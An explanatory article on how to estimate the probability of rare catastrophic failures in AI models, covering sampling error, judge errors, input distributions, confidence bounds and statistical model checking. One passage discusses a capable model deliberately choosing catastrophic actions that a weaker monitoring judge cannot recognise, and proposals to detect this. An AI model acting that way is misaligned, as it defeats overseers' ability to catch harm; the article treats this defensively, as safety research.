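# Estimating the probability of rare catastrophic failures in AI models

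## What a failure probability is and why sampling cannot measure a small one

The failure probability of an AI model is the chance that the model does some specified bad thing when it handles one input from a specified source. Developers usually measure it by running the model many times and counting the failures. This works for a failure that occurs once in a hundred runs. If a failure occurs once in a million runs, a test of practical size will usually miss it, but a widely used model will still produce it because users send so many requests. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a research summary from Anthropic, compares the thousands of examples in an evaluation with the billions of queries that a released model might process in a day.

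Statisticians, physicists and engineers have long studied rare events. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) mentions rare diseases, commercial aircraft accidents and faults in mass production, and uses methods that physicists and chemists built for simulating molecules. It describes the study of rare events in language models, the systems behind chatbots, as still at an early stage.

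### How a language model produces an output

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which its developers set by training it on data. It processes an input through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations.

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary from the activations of its last layer. Software then converts the logits into probabilities, samples one token from them and adds it to the text. This repeats until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional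 on the text before it.

A setting called the sampling temperature, T, controls how the software picks each token. A token with logit z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T). If two tokens have logits 5 and 2, the first is about 20 times as likely as the second at temperature 1 (e³) and about 400 times as likely at temperature 0.5 (e⁶). At temperature 0 the software always picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy or argmax decoding, so the same prompt gives the same reply every time. At any temperature above 0, unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, every token has a positive probability, and so does every reply, including harmful ones.

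### The definition

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, build the failure probability p from a model, an input distribution and an event. Write M for the model, D for the distribution (the probabilities with which the possible inputs arise) and C for the event, the exact condition on an output that counts as a failure. Then

p = P( C(M(x)) = 1 ), where x comes from D.

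The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses an imaginary engineering assistant as its example. The input x is a project description, and M(x) is the action the assistant suggests. C is a detector that returns 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm. In experiments, the event can be something harmless that is easy to check. Wu and Hilton ask how often a small model's top-scoring next token is one particular token.

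A model's failure probability p is defined only for a particular D and C. The engineering assistant may have a far higher p on requests from people who want a weapon than on requests from bridge builders, and a stricter detector would raise both values. Choosing D and C well is hard, but once they are fixed, p is a definite number.

### Two sources of chance

The failure probability p depends on two sources of randomness, which input arrives and which output the model samples for that input. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) isolate the second by defining the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that one sampled output for that query shows the behavior in question. The failure probability is the average of the elicitation probabilities over all inputs, weighted by how often each input arises. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*,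 Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) write their failure probability in this form for arithmetic word problems, where a failure occurs when the majority vote among several sampled answers is wrong.

Very different models can have the same average failure probability. Suppose model A has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on every prompt, while model B always fails on one prompt in a million and never fails on the rest. Both have p = 10⁻⁶. The developer of model B can eliminate the failures by blocking the bad prompts, if anyone can find them, but model A has no bad prompts to block. Model B is also more dangerous when users are hostile, because a user who learns a bad prompt can trigger the failure at will.

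Several methods deal with only one of the two sources of randomness. Wu and Hilton set the temperature to 0, so only the input is random. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) also set it to 0 in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, where they estimate how often random prompts make a model produce extremely long or repetitive replies. Dorman and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and study only the sampled outputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do the same for one harmful request at a time in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

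Converting one kind of result into the other requires more information. If a particular bomb-making question has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, and one request in 10,000 is that question, then the question adds 10⁻⁸ to p. A study with fixed prompts measures the elicitation probability but not how often users ask the question. Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, points out that one can formally remove the distinction by treating the randomness of the output as extra random bits attached to the input. That keeps the definition simple, but anyone estimating p still has to sample or otherwise account for both sources of randomness.

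### Small probabilities at large scale

If a model handles N independent uses, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

and the expected number of failures is Np. For p = 10⁻⁶ and a million uses, the expected number is one and the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Angell and colleagues use these same figures for a model with a million queries a day and treat the two quantities as equal. The approximation is good when Np is far below one. At Np = 1 it is rough, since on 37% of days nothing would happen, and other days would bring two failures or more.

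When queries have known but different elicitation probabilities pᵢ, Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one failure as one minus the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all the queries. Both formulas assume that uses are independent. If they aren't, for instance because one person keeps retrying a prompt, the expected number of failures is still Np, but the failures can cluster, which changes the chance of seeing at least one.

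A difference in accuracy that looks trivial on a test can mean many more failures over a large number of queries. Kim and colleagues compare a model that is right 99.9% of the time with one that is right 99.999% of the time. Over a million queries, the first fails about 1,000 times and the second about 10.

The formula also applies to a single query asked repeatedly, with the elicitation probability in place of p. Angell and colleagues tested this on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any tricks to get around the models' refusals. For each request, they took one greedy reply and then sampled 10,000 replies at temperature 1. A second model judged which replies were harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 1.6% with greedy replies to 74.0% with sampled ones. The share rose from 1.6% to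 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

Some of that rise could come from the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the requests even if no reply were harmful. The judge probably does better than this, since a constant error rate above roughly 2 in 100,000 would have produced more flags than Olmo received. Most of Llama's 74% should therefore be real, unless the judge errs much more often on Llama's replies. The finding applies to people who ask thousands of times and does not give the chance that an ordinary user, asking once, gets a harmful reply.

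### The error of direct sampling

The obvious way to estimate p is to run the model on n independent random inputs, count the failures and divide by n. This is called direct sampling, or naive or crude Monte Carlo. The estimate is correct on average, but it can vary too much from one set of inputs to another.

Each run gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The average of n independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the typical size of its error, the standard error, is the square root of that. What matters is this error compared with p. An estimate of zero for a true value of 10⁻⁶ is off by only one millionth, but over a billion uses it is the difference between no failures and a thousand. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) makes the general point that an estimate of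 a tiny probability is only meaningful if its error is small relative to that probability. Dividing the standard error by p gives

relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

A test of n runs produces np failures on average, and the relative error of the estimate depends on that number, regardless of how many runs it takes to reach it. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, so at p = 10⁻⁶ the test needs 100 ÷ 10⁻⁶ = 10⁸ runs. Kim and colleagues do the same calculation for p = 10⁻⁵, a model that is right 99.999% of the time, and get 10⁷ runs.

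These figures are for one standard error, and the true value lies within that distance of the estimate only about two times in three. A stricter requirement takes more samples. *Rare-Event Simulation of Outage Probability in GSC/MRC Systems under Rician Fading* (2025), a paper on radio links, gives 1.54 × 10¹² as the number of samples needed to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 5% with 95% confidence.

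| Failure probability p | Runs for a 10% relative error | Chance of at least one failure in a million uses | Expected failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁶ | over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 63% | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 1% | 10 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | 0.1% | 1 |

If a run costs one cent, including the judge's verdict, measuring p = 10⁻⁶ to within 10% costs a million dollars. A large company could pay that once but would not want to pay it for every event and every new version of a model. Measuring p = 10⁻⁹ to the same precision costs a billion dollars. At that probability, a model that handles a billion requests a day fails about once a day, and its developer would need test runs equal to 100 days of full traffic to measure the failure probability.

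With fewer runs, the estimate is usually worthless, and the tester cannot tell this from the result. If p is again 10⁻⁶, 100,000 runs have a 90% chance of producing no failures, which gives an estimate of zero. One failure gives an estimate of 10⁻⁵, ten times too high. No possible result is near the true value, because direct sampling can only return multiples of 1/n. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, where they consider direct sampling infeasible.

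### Finding, bounding and estimating

Someone who cannot do 10⁸ runs may still be able to answer a different question. They can look for a single failure without asking how likely it is, bound p from above by showing with stated confidence that it is no larger than some value, or estimate p itself. Engineers already separate some of these tasks. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), which covers systems that act in the physical world, treats searching for a failure, called falsification, separately from estimating its probability, and links estimation to acceptance and certification.

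Wu and Hilton give an example from cryptography in which we can do one of these tasks but not the other. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a string of 256 bits, called a hash. It is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. Suppose that a network receives long random strings as inputs, computes the SHA-256 hash of each one, and produces a catastrophic output exactly when the first 100 bits of the hash are all zero.

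- **Finding a failure:** The best known approach is to try inputs until one works, which would take about 10³⁰ attempts. In practice nobody will find one.
- **Bounding p:** Let a tester run a million random inputs and see no failure. If p were above 3 × 10⁻⁶, a clean record of that length would have had a chance below 5%, so the tester can state 3 × 10⁻⁶ as an upper bound with 95% confidence.
- **Estimating p:** A person who examines the network and recognizes the function can reason that each output bit is as likely to be 0 as 1. The estimate is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

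The bound is correct, but it is more than 24 orders of magnitude above the estimate. The failed search doesn't measure the probability, and a successful one wouldn't have either. Eshra and colleagues make this criticism of automated red teaming, in which one program searches for prompts that make a model misbehave. The program finds failures by steering toward them, so its results don't show how often failures would arise under the original distribution. The Alignment Research Center is interested in the opposite case, estimating the frequency of failures that are too rare for any search to find.

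The SHA-256 estimate assumes that the output bits behave like fair coin flips, which nobody has proved. If some undiscovered regularity prevented the first 100 bits from all being zero, p would be exactly zero, and the million test runs would have looked the same.

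## Choosing the event and the input distribution

A failure probability depends on the event, the input distribution, the judge that decides whether the event happened, and the unit that counts as one trial. Changing any of these four can change the probability by orders of magnitude, even if the model stays the same. The unit could be a token, a reply, a conversation, a year of deployment, or a run of an agent, which is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions.

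Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives an example of a claim precise enough to test. A company whose language model answers billing questions accepts a new version only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure per billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%. Only failures of severity 3 or higher count, such as materially wrong advice or the disclosure of private account details. A conversation starts with a new dispute and ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, is handed over to staff, or gives up, or when the conversation reaches a length limit. The company still has to decide whether a handover is a success and how to classify abandoned conversations. It also has to record which judge it used, because a new judge can change the measured failure rate even if the service stays the same.

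### The unit

Suppose each reply from a model has an independent 10⁻⁶ chance of being harmful. Suppose also that a reply has 500 tokens, a conversation has 10 replies, an agent run has 1,000 replies, and the service produces a billion replies a day.

| Unit | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Token | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reply | 10⁻⁶ |
| Conversation | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Agent run | about 10⁻³ |
| Year of deployment | 365,000 expected failures |

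All five rows describe the same model. A developer could truthfully report two failures per billion tokens or one failure per thousand agent runs.

The conversion is only this simple when failures are independent. If conversations with at least one harmful reply contain five on average, the same number of harmful replies is spread over a fifth as many conversations, and the rate per conversation is 2 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵. Failures probably cluster within conversations, since each reply becomes part of the text that the model continues. A tester who wants a rate per conversation should therefore count the conversations that contain a harmful reply instead of converting the rate per reply.

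Counting trials in the wrong unit can also make a system look safer than it is. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that allows or blocks a self-driving car's planned maneuvers. They count each of the monitor's decisions as one trial, rather than each sensor reading. If the sensors took ten readings for every decision, dividing the number of failures by the number of readings would make the failure rate look ten times lower.

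### When the judge flags harmless outputs

Let p be the true failure probability, s the share of real failures that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The share of all outputs that it flags is then

flagged share = s·p + f·(1 − p).

Suppose a model's true failure rate is p = 10⁻⁶, and a judge catches every real failure but also flags harmless outputs at a rate of f = 10⁻⁴. In 100 million outputs, there are about 100 real failures and 10,000 false flags. Only about one flag in 100 is a real failure, so the raw flag rate is about 100 times the true failure rate.

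If s and f are known, solving the equation for p removes this error:

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect diagnostic test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language model judges. They estimate s and f from a calibration set of outputs that both people and the judge have labeled.

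When failures are rare, the correction needs an extremely accurate value of f. In the example, the flagged share is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, and the correct f, 1.00 × 10⁻⁴, gives the right answer of 10⁻⁶. A value of f that is 1% too low (0.99 × 10⁻⁴) doubles the estimate to 2 × 10⁻⁶. A value 1% too high (1.01 × 10⁻⁴) reduces it to zero, and anything higher makes it negative.

In the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, uncertainty about f contributes roughly f/m to the variance of the estimate, where m is the number of harmless outputs in the calibration set. To bring this contribution down to a standard error of 10⁻⁶, which is still as large as p, people would have to label 10⁸ harmless outputs. If they labeled 10⁸ random outputs instead, they would find about 100 real failures and could estimate p directly to within 10%, without a judge.

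It takes less work to have people review only the outputs the judge flags. In the example, they would read about 10,100 outputs instead of 10⁸. The reviewers need to be accurate, though, because wrongly confirming even 1% of the false flags would add 100 spurious failures to the 100 real ones.

Published tests of judges are far too small to establish a false-positive rate f of 10⁻⁴. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four openly available safety judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies, and the judges wrongly flagged between 10% and 22% of the harmless ones. Most ordinary traffic is probably easier to judge than these examples, many of which came from benchmarks of harmful requests. But with only 50 harmless replies, the smallest nonzero error rate the test could show was 2%.

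*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) improves the correction by estimating p, s and f together and using the human labels to restrict s and f to plausible intervals. The method can also do this separately for groups of outputs on which the judge is more or less confident. In the paper's experiments, this version reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. For a rare failure, the interval for f would still be much too wide. If people labeled 1,000 harmless outputs and the judge flagged none of them, the interval would reach above one in 1,000, which is a thousand times larger than a p of 10⁻⁶.

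Reusing one calibration set for several models is also a problem, because a judge can make different errors on different models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality by J = s − f, the denominator of the correction. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. In the case study, a correction that shared calibration between the two models could confidently rank the worse one higher. Fiedler recommends reporting J and its difference between models before trusting a corrected estimate. This is good advice for common failures, but a high J does not guarantee accurate results for rare ones. The judge in the example above has a J of almost 1, and its raw result is still wrong by a factor of 100.

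### When the judge misses failures

Missed failures distort the estimate less if they are random. A judge that randomly misses half of all failures halves the estimate of p, which matters little when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. The judges that Eiras and colleagues tested missed between 2% and 50% of harmful replies.

However, judges' misses are rarely random. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite the same replies as stories. Human reviewers still agreed with the original labels, but the share of harmful replies that one judge missed rose from 12% to 36%. Judges may do even worse on replies that attackers obtained with specially built prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels on 6,442 such samples and finds that the judges are on average only slightly better than chance. If a judge misses every failure of one kind, the estimate for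 that kind is zero however many outputs the tester collects.

Measuring s is also hard when failures are rare, because the tester needs real failures to try the judge on. At p = 10⁻⁶, a random sample of 100,000 outputs will probably contain none. The tester then has to write failures by hand or provoke them, and the judge may recognize these more easily than the ones that arise in use.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers a harder case, in which the model under test is more capable than its judge and may be trying to fool it. ARC's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted model as the judge and give it several advantages. The judge could spend more time on each action than the stronger model did, question the stronger model about the purpose of each part of the action, run its own experiments, and flag anything it does not understand.

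A sufficiently capable model might still find a catastrophic action that looks harmless to the weaker model judging it. ARC argues that the estimate remains useful if the judge has even a small chance of recognizing such actions. The estimate of p would be too low, but a model that deliberately causes harm would still score higher than a harmless one. The method fails if the judge can never recognize some catastrophic actions and the stronger model can identify them. A harmful model could then take only those actions, and its estimated failure probability would be no higher than a harmless model's.

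False flags also limit this argument. A harmless model may sometimes produce an action that the judge wrongly flags as catastrophic, much as small changes to a picture can fool an image classifier. If this happens more often than a harmful model takes a catastrophic action, the estimates cannot distinguish the harmful model from the harmless one. Telling the judge to flag anything unfamiliar makes false flags more likely.

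ARC proposes to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks at the computation inside the model as well as its output. An action can look harmless because it is harmless, or because the model chose it to look that way. ARC hopes to tell which by examining the internal processes that produced the action. It has a research plan for this but not a working detector. ARC gave this work lower priority than estimation because it thought finding a useful definition of catastrophe was easier than estimating its probability.

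### Where the inputs come from

The simplest input distribution to work with is a formal one, a rule that a program can sample from, such as "256 random bits". The tester knows the exact probability of every input, but the inputs are unlike what people send to a chatbot. ARC discusses widening the training distribution by adding noise. With enough noise, every possible input has a nonzero probability, so the distribution includes any catastrophic inputs that exist, though no user would ever send most of them.

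Benchmark prompts look more realistic, but their authors usually select them to be difficult or varied, not to match how often people ask each question. They help developers find faults but don't measure how often those faults matter. Zhao illustrates the difference with a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

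Logged traffic records what people actually ask, but it is incomplete because privacy rules restrict what a company can keep and some groups of users appear only a few times. A log of 100,000 requests will probably contain no example of a request type that occurs once in a million requests. Replaying logged conversations to a new model is also imperfect, because the later turns depend on what the old model answered.

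For agents, a tester can build simulated environments that respond to the model's actions. A simulation can produce situations that are too dangerous or unusual to wait for, but its designer chooses how often each one occurs. Simulation can also help determine whether a failure happened. When Salako and Muhammad's vehicle monitor blocks a maneuver, the car brakes and nobody sees whether the original plan would have caused a crash. An analyst has to reconstruct that outcome, and the answer depends on the model used for the reconstruction.

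Deliberate attacks can also define a distribution. ARC suggests treating a red team's search procedure as a random source of inputs. The failure probability is then the chance that one attempt succeeds, which can be above zero even if every attempt so far has failed.

### The operational profile

Reliability engineers call the distribution of inputs in actual use the operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. In its evaluation, GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the questions correctly on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resemble the easier test and the rest resemble the harder one, the failure probability is about 13%. It rises to about 41% if those proportions are reversed.

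Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, show how to build such a profile into an estimate for a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories. They cut the space of possible inputs into small cells and calculate

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ,

where wᵢ is the share of use that falls into cell i and pᵢ is the chance of a wrong classification there. In their main example, each input was a point in a square and the classifier had to assign it to one of two classes. They measured the smallest distance between two data points of different classes and made the cells slightly narrower, so that each cell should have only one correct answer. This gave 250 × 250 cells. They estimated the weights from how densely the data covered each region, and tested the classifier on random points inside each cell.

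The average error over all cells was 0.30%, but weighting the cells by use raised it to 0.49%. The classifier made most of its mistakes near the border between the classes, where inputs were most common. The error on an ordinary test set was 1.8%, nearly four times the weighted estimate. One possible reason is that many cells contained no data, and in those the method used the classifier's own majority answer as the correct one. It therefore counted no errors in any such cell where the classifier was wrong throughout.

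The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 250 divisions along each dimension, a two-dimensional space has 62,500 cells and a sixteen-dimensional one has about 2 × 10³⁸. For images, Zhao and colleagues compressed the data to 8 or 16 dimensions and examined only the most heavily used cells. They suggest covering perhaps 99% of use and assuming the model fails on all the rest. That assumption adds 0.01 to the upper limit on p, so the method cannot show that p is near 10⁻⁶.

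Text has no natural grid, so work on language models groups requests by subject or difficulty. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues divide use into domains such as law and coding, and coding further by programming language. They assume that every task starts in a new session, which excludes long conversations and most agents. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses a usage log to estimate each category's share as an interval. The interval narrows as the log grows, and its remaining width adds uncertainty to the final reliability claim.

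The weight of one small category of inputs can determine the estimated probability of a rare failure. If a model fails only on one kind of request, like model B in the previous section, p is ten times higher if users send that kind ten times as often. More tests of the model will not show how often users send it. Elicitation probabilities can also vary within a category, even between two wordings of the same question.

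### Cases that strain the definition

Harm can build up across replies that are each harmless. Someone who wants to build a weapon could ask 50 chemistry questions that each have an innocent answer. The failure rate per reply would be zero, and the correct rate per user could not be calculated from it. The definition still works if the unit is everything one user receives in a month and the judge reads all of it together. Some harms need a larger unit. If a model slightly favors one political view in millions of conversations, the effect appears only across the whole deployment. A year of deployment is then a single trial, and nobody can run a million of them, so an estimate would have to come from a simulation or from a theory of how the small effects add up.

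The judge reports only the events it is instructed to look for, so p leaves out all others. A developer may have good evidence that a model almost never gives instructions for making explosives, but no evidence about a harm that nobody considered. Zhao makes a related point about reliability in general, that a safety argument also needs a separate analysis of possible hazards. A broader instruction, such as flagging anything a careful reviewer would object to, covers more events but produces more false flags. Storing complete inputs and outputs also helps, because a judge can check the same runs for any new event that someone thinks of later.

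**Failures of different severity.** Suppose a failure has probability 10⁻⁶ and usually costs $1,000, but one failure in 1,000 costs $1 billion. The ordinary failures contribute about a tenth of a cent to the expected cost of each use, and the very expensive ones contribute $1. Almost all of the expected cost therefore comes from an event with probability 10⁻⁹, which has almost no effect on an estimate of the overall failure rate. The tester can estimate a separate probability for each level of severity, but the worst levels are the rarest and need the most tests.

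Estimating the probability of one kind of failure requires records that separate it from other kinds. Salako and Muhammad give an invented example in which a vehicle monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log records only the total of four failures, the number of missed dangers could be anything from zero to four. They find that even assessors who try to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

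## Confidence bounds from repeated tests

Measuring a failure probability p of 10⁻⁶ to within 10% takes about 100 million runs, but a tester may only need to know that p is below an acceptable limit. After about three million runs without a failure, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 10⁻⁶. The calculation doesn't depend on the model's internals, so it applies to both a small image classifier and the largest language model.

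### The zero-failure bound

If a model has failure probability p, the chance that n independent runs produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability p is about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and e⁻³ is about 0.05. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p = 10⁻⁶ gives about 2,996,000 runs. For 99% confidence, the tester needs 4.6 million runs without a failure.

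The 95% confidence level means that a model with p above 10⁻⁶ would get through three million runs without a failure less than 5% of the time. The probability that the tested model has p below 10⁻⁶ may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

Models that meet the limit often fail this test too. A model with p = 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of finishing without a failure. A 95% chance requires a p of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. A tester can plan a longer test that allows some failures. 4.7 million runs with one failure support the same bound, as do 6.3 million with two.

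### Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality is a standard result that limits how far an observed share is likely to be from the true probability. For n independent runs, the chance of an error of at least ε is at most

2e^(−2nε²).

Setting this to 5% gives n = ln(40)/(2ε²). For an error of 10⁻⁶, that is about 1.8 × 10¹² runs, roughly 600,000 times as many as the zero-failure bound needs.

Most of the difference comes from the variance of a single run, which Hoeffding's inequality does not use. The inequality holds for every p, including p = 0.5, where the variance is 0.25. At p = 10⁻⁶ the variance is about 10⁻⁶, or 250,000 times smaller. The inequality also covers errors in both directions whatever the test finds, while the 3/n bound applies only when no run fails. Even the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality would show only that p is below 7 × 10⁻⁴ after three million runs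 without a failure.

The inequality is useful when p is not small. Estimating any probability to within 0.01 takes at most about 18,400 runs.

### Statistical model checking

Computer scientists developed a general method for such tests, called statistical model checking, to verify systems that behave partly at random, such as communication networks. The tester states a property precisely enough for a program to check it, such as "the car reaches the goal within 100 steps without touching a wall". The tester then runs the system many times, checks the property on each run, and uses a statistical test to decide whether the probability that the property holds meets a required threshold.

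The older alternative, exhaustive model checking, works from a formal description of every state the system can be in and every way it can move between them. An algorithm uses this description to compute the probability that the property holds, with no sampling error. However, each component added to the system multiplies the number of states. Some related tools prove properties of neural networks from their weights, but *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes networks with millions or billions of parameters as generally too large for these tools.

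Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that most practical applications can tolerate some risk, so it is enough to show that violations are sufficiently rare, without proving that there are none.

*Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) introduced the statistical approach. Its procedure needs only sample runs of the system. The user sets one limit on the probability of rejecting a property that holds and another on the probability of accepting a property that doesn't.

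No finite test can reliably separate a probability just below the threshold from one just above it. Younes and Simmons therefore let the user choose a band around the threshold, called the indifference region, in which either answer is acceptable. A narrower band requires more runs, and for rare failures the band has to be narrow in absolute terms, because a band 0.01 wide contains every failure probability that matters.

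### Wald's sequential test

Younes and Simmons used the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in the 1940s. The tester updates a score after every run and stops when the evidence is strong enough, instead of fixing the number of runs beforehand.

Suppose the tester wants to decide whether p is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵, with a 5% chance of error either way. The score is the probability of the results so far if p = 10⁻⁶, divided by their probability if p = 10⁻⁵. It starts at 1.

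- Each clean run multiplies the score by (1 − 10⁻⁶)/(1 − 10⁻⁵), or about 1.000009.
- Each failure multiplies it by 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁵ = 0.1.
- The tester accepts 10⁻⁶ when the score reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, and accepts 10⁻⁵ when it falls to 1/19.

If nothing fails, the score reaches 19 after ln(19)/(9 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 327,000 runs. One failure adds about 256,000 runs to that total. Two failures within the first 184,000 runs end the test in favor of 10⁻⁵.

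A fixed-length test with the same error limits as the sequential test takes about 630,000 runs and accepts a failure probability p of 10⁻⁶ if at most two runs fail. The sequential test takes about 420,000 runs on average if p is 10⁻⁶ and about 250,000 if p is 10⁻⁵.

Wald's stopping values are approximate. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) reports that the sum of the two error rates stays within the chosen total, although one rate can slightly exceed its own limit. In this example, a model with p = 10⁻⁵ passes 5.1% of the time, and one with p = 10⁻⁶ fails 2.4% of the time.

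A pass after 327,000 runs without a failure rules out p = 10⁻⁵, but it does not show that p is at most 10⁻⁶. The zero-failure bound from the same runs is 9.2 × 10⁻⁶, and a model with p = 5 × 10⁻⁶, in the indifference region, would complete them without a failure 19% of the time. The sequential test needs fewer runs than the three million required to show that p is at most 10⁻⁶, mostly because it only has to rule out 10⁻⁵.

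### Applications to neural networks

Statistical model checking requires every choice in the system to have a probability. If a simulated car may steer left or right and nothing determines which, there is no single crash probability to estimate. In *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020) use a trained neural network to make such choices. The simulator passes the current state to the network, the network picks an action, and the simulator randomly draws the result.

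Their test case is Racetrack, a game in which a car crosses a grid to a goal line without hitting a wall. The road is slippery, so each attempt to change speed or direction fails 20% of the time. In later experiments they used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior, to train small networks to drive. They then estimated the crash probability from every starting square to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. The crash probability was mostly below 0.1 on the smallest track, but above 0.5 from large areas of the other two.

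The estimates revealed a fault that was not visible in the training scores. Between 70,000 and 90,000 rounds of training, one network's average reward rose slightly, while its chance of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 25%. The method also scaled to larger problems. As the researchers made the grid finer, the number of states grew to almost 150 million, but the number of runs needed per starting square barely changed.

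Racetrack has exact rules, which most uses of AI lack. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists the method's need for a formal, executable model of the task as a limitation. A precision of 0.01 is also far too coarse for rare failures. More recent work, such as *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2025), samples possible strategies to handle systems whose choices are still open.

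In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) test image classifiers with a tool called PROVERO. They make small random changes to one image and ask whether p, the share of changed versions that the network classifies differently, is at most θ. The user chooses the limit θ, a margin η and an error rate δ. PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if p ≤ θ, and "no" with probability at least 1 − δ if p > θ + η.

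PROVERO starts with tests that need few samples. If the limit is 0.1 and the true p is 0.3, a small sample can show that p is well above the limit. If the small sample is inconclusive, the program tests ranges closer to the limit, halving the distance each time. It needs 4,246 samples in this example, while the baseline method that Baluta and colleagues use would need over 55 million to estimate p to the chosen precision of 0.001.

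PROVERO was tested on 38 networks, including five large ones with 15 to 50 million hidden units. ERAN, a leading tool for exhaustive proofs, ran out of time on all five. On the 33 smaller networks, PROVERO gave a definite answer in more than 95% of cases. The comparison favors PROVERO somewhat, because a "yes" from ERAN means that no change of the given size alters the classification, which is a much stronger claim than a "yes" from PROVERO.

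The strictest setting was θ = 10⁻⁴ with η = 10⁻³ and δ = 1%. Because of the margin η, a "yes" supports only the claim that p is at most 1.1 × 10⁻³. At this setting, PROVERO used about 80,000 samples per image, 687 times fewer than the baseline. Much of that saving arises because the baseline uses far more samples than necessary. A fixed test based on exact binomial probabilities gives the same guarantee with about 10,600 samples and allows up to four failures. PROVERO needs more because it relies on Chernoff bounds, which are general inequalities like Hoeffding's and looser than the exact calculation.

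### What the guarantee assumes

These bounds hold for any model, even a complicated one or one that acts to hide its failures, as long as the test runs are independent draws from the distribution the claim is about.

Trials can easily fail to be independent. Suppose a tester samples 100 replies to each of 30,000 random prompts, for three million replies in total. If the model always fails on some prompts and never on others, the tester has only 30,000 independent trials, and the bound is 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁶. Baluta and colleagues also require that a network carry no information from one trial to the next, which excludes an assistant that remembers earlier conversations unless the tester resets it each time.

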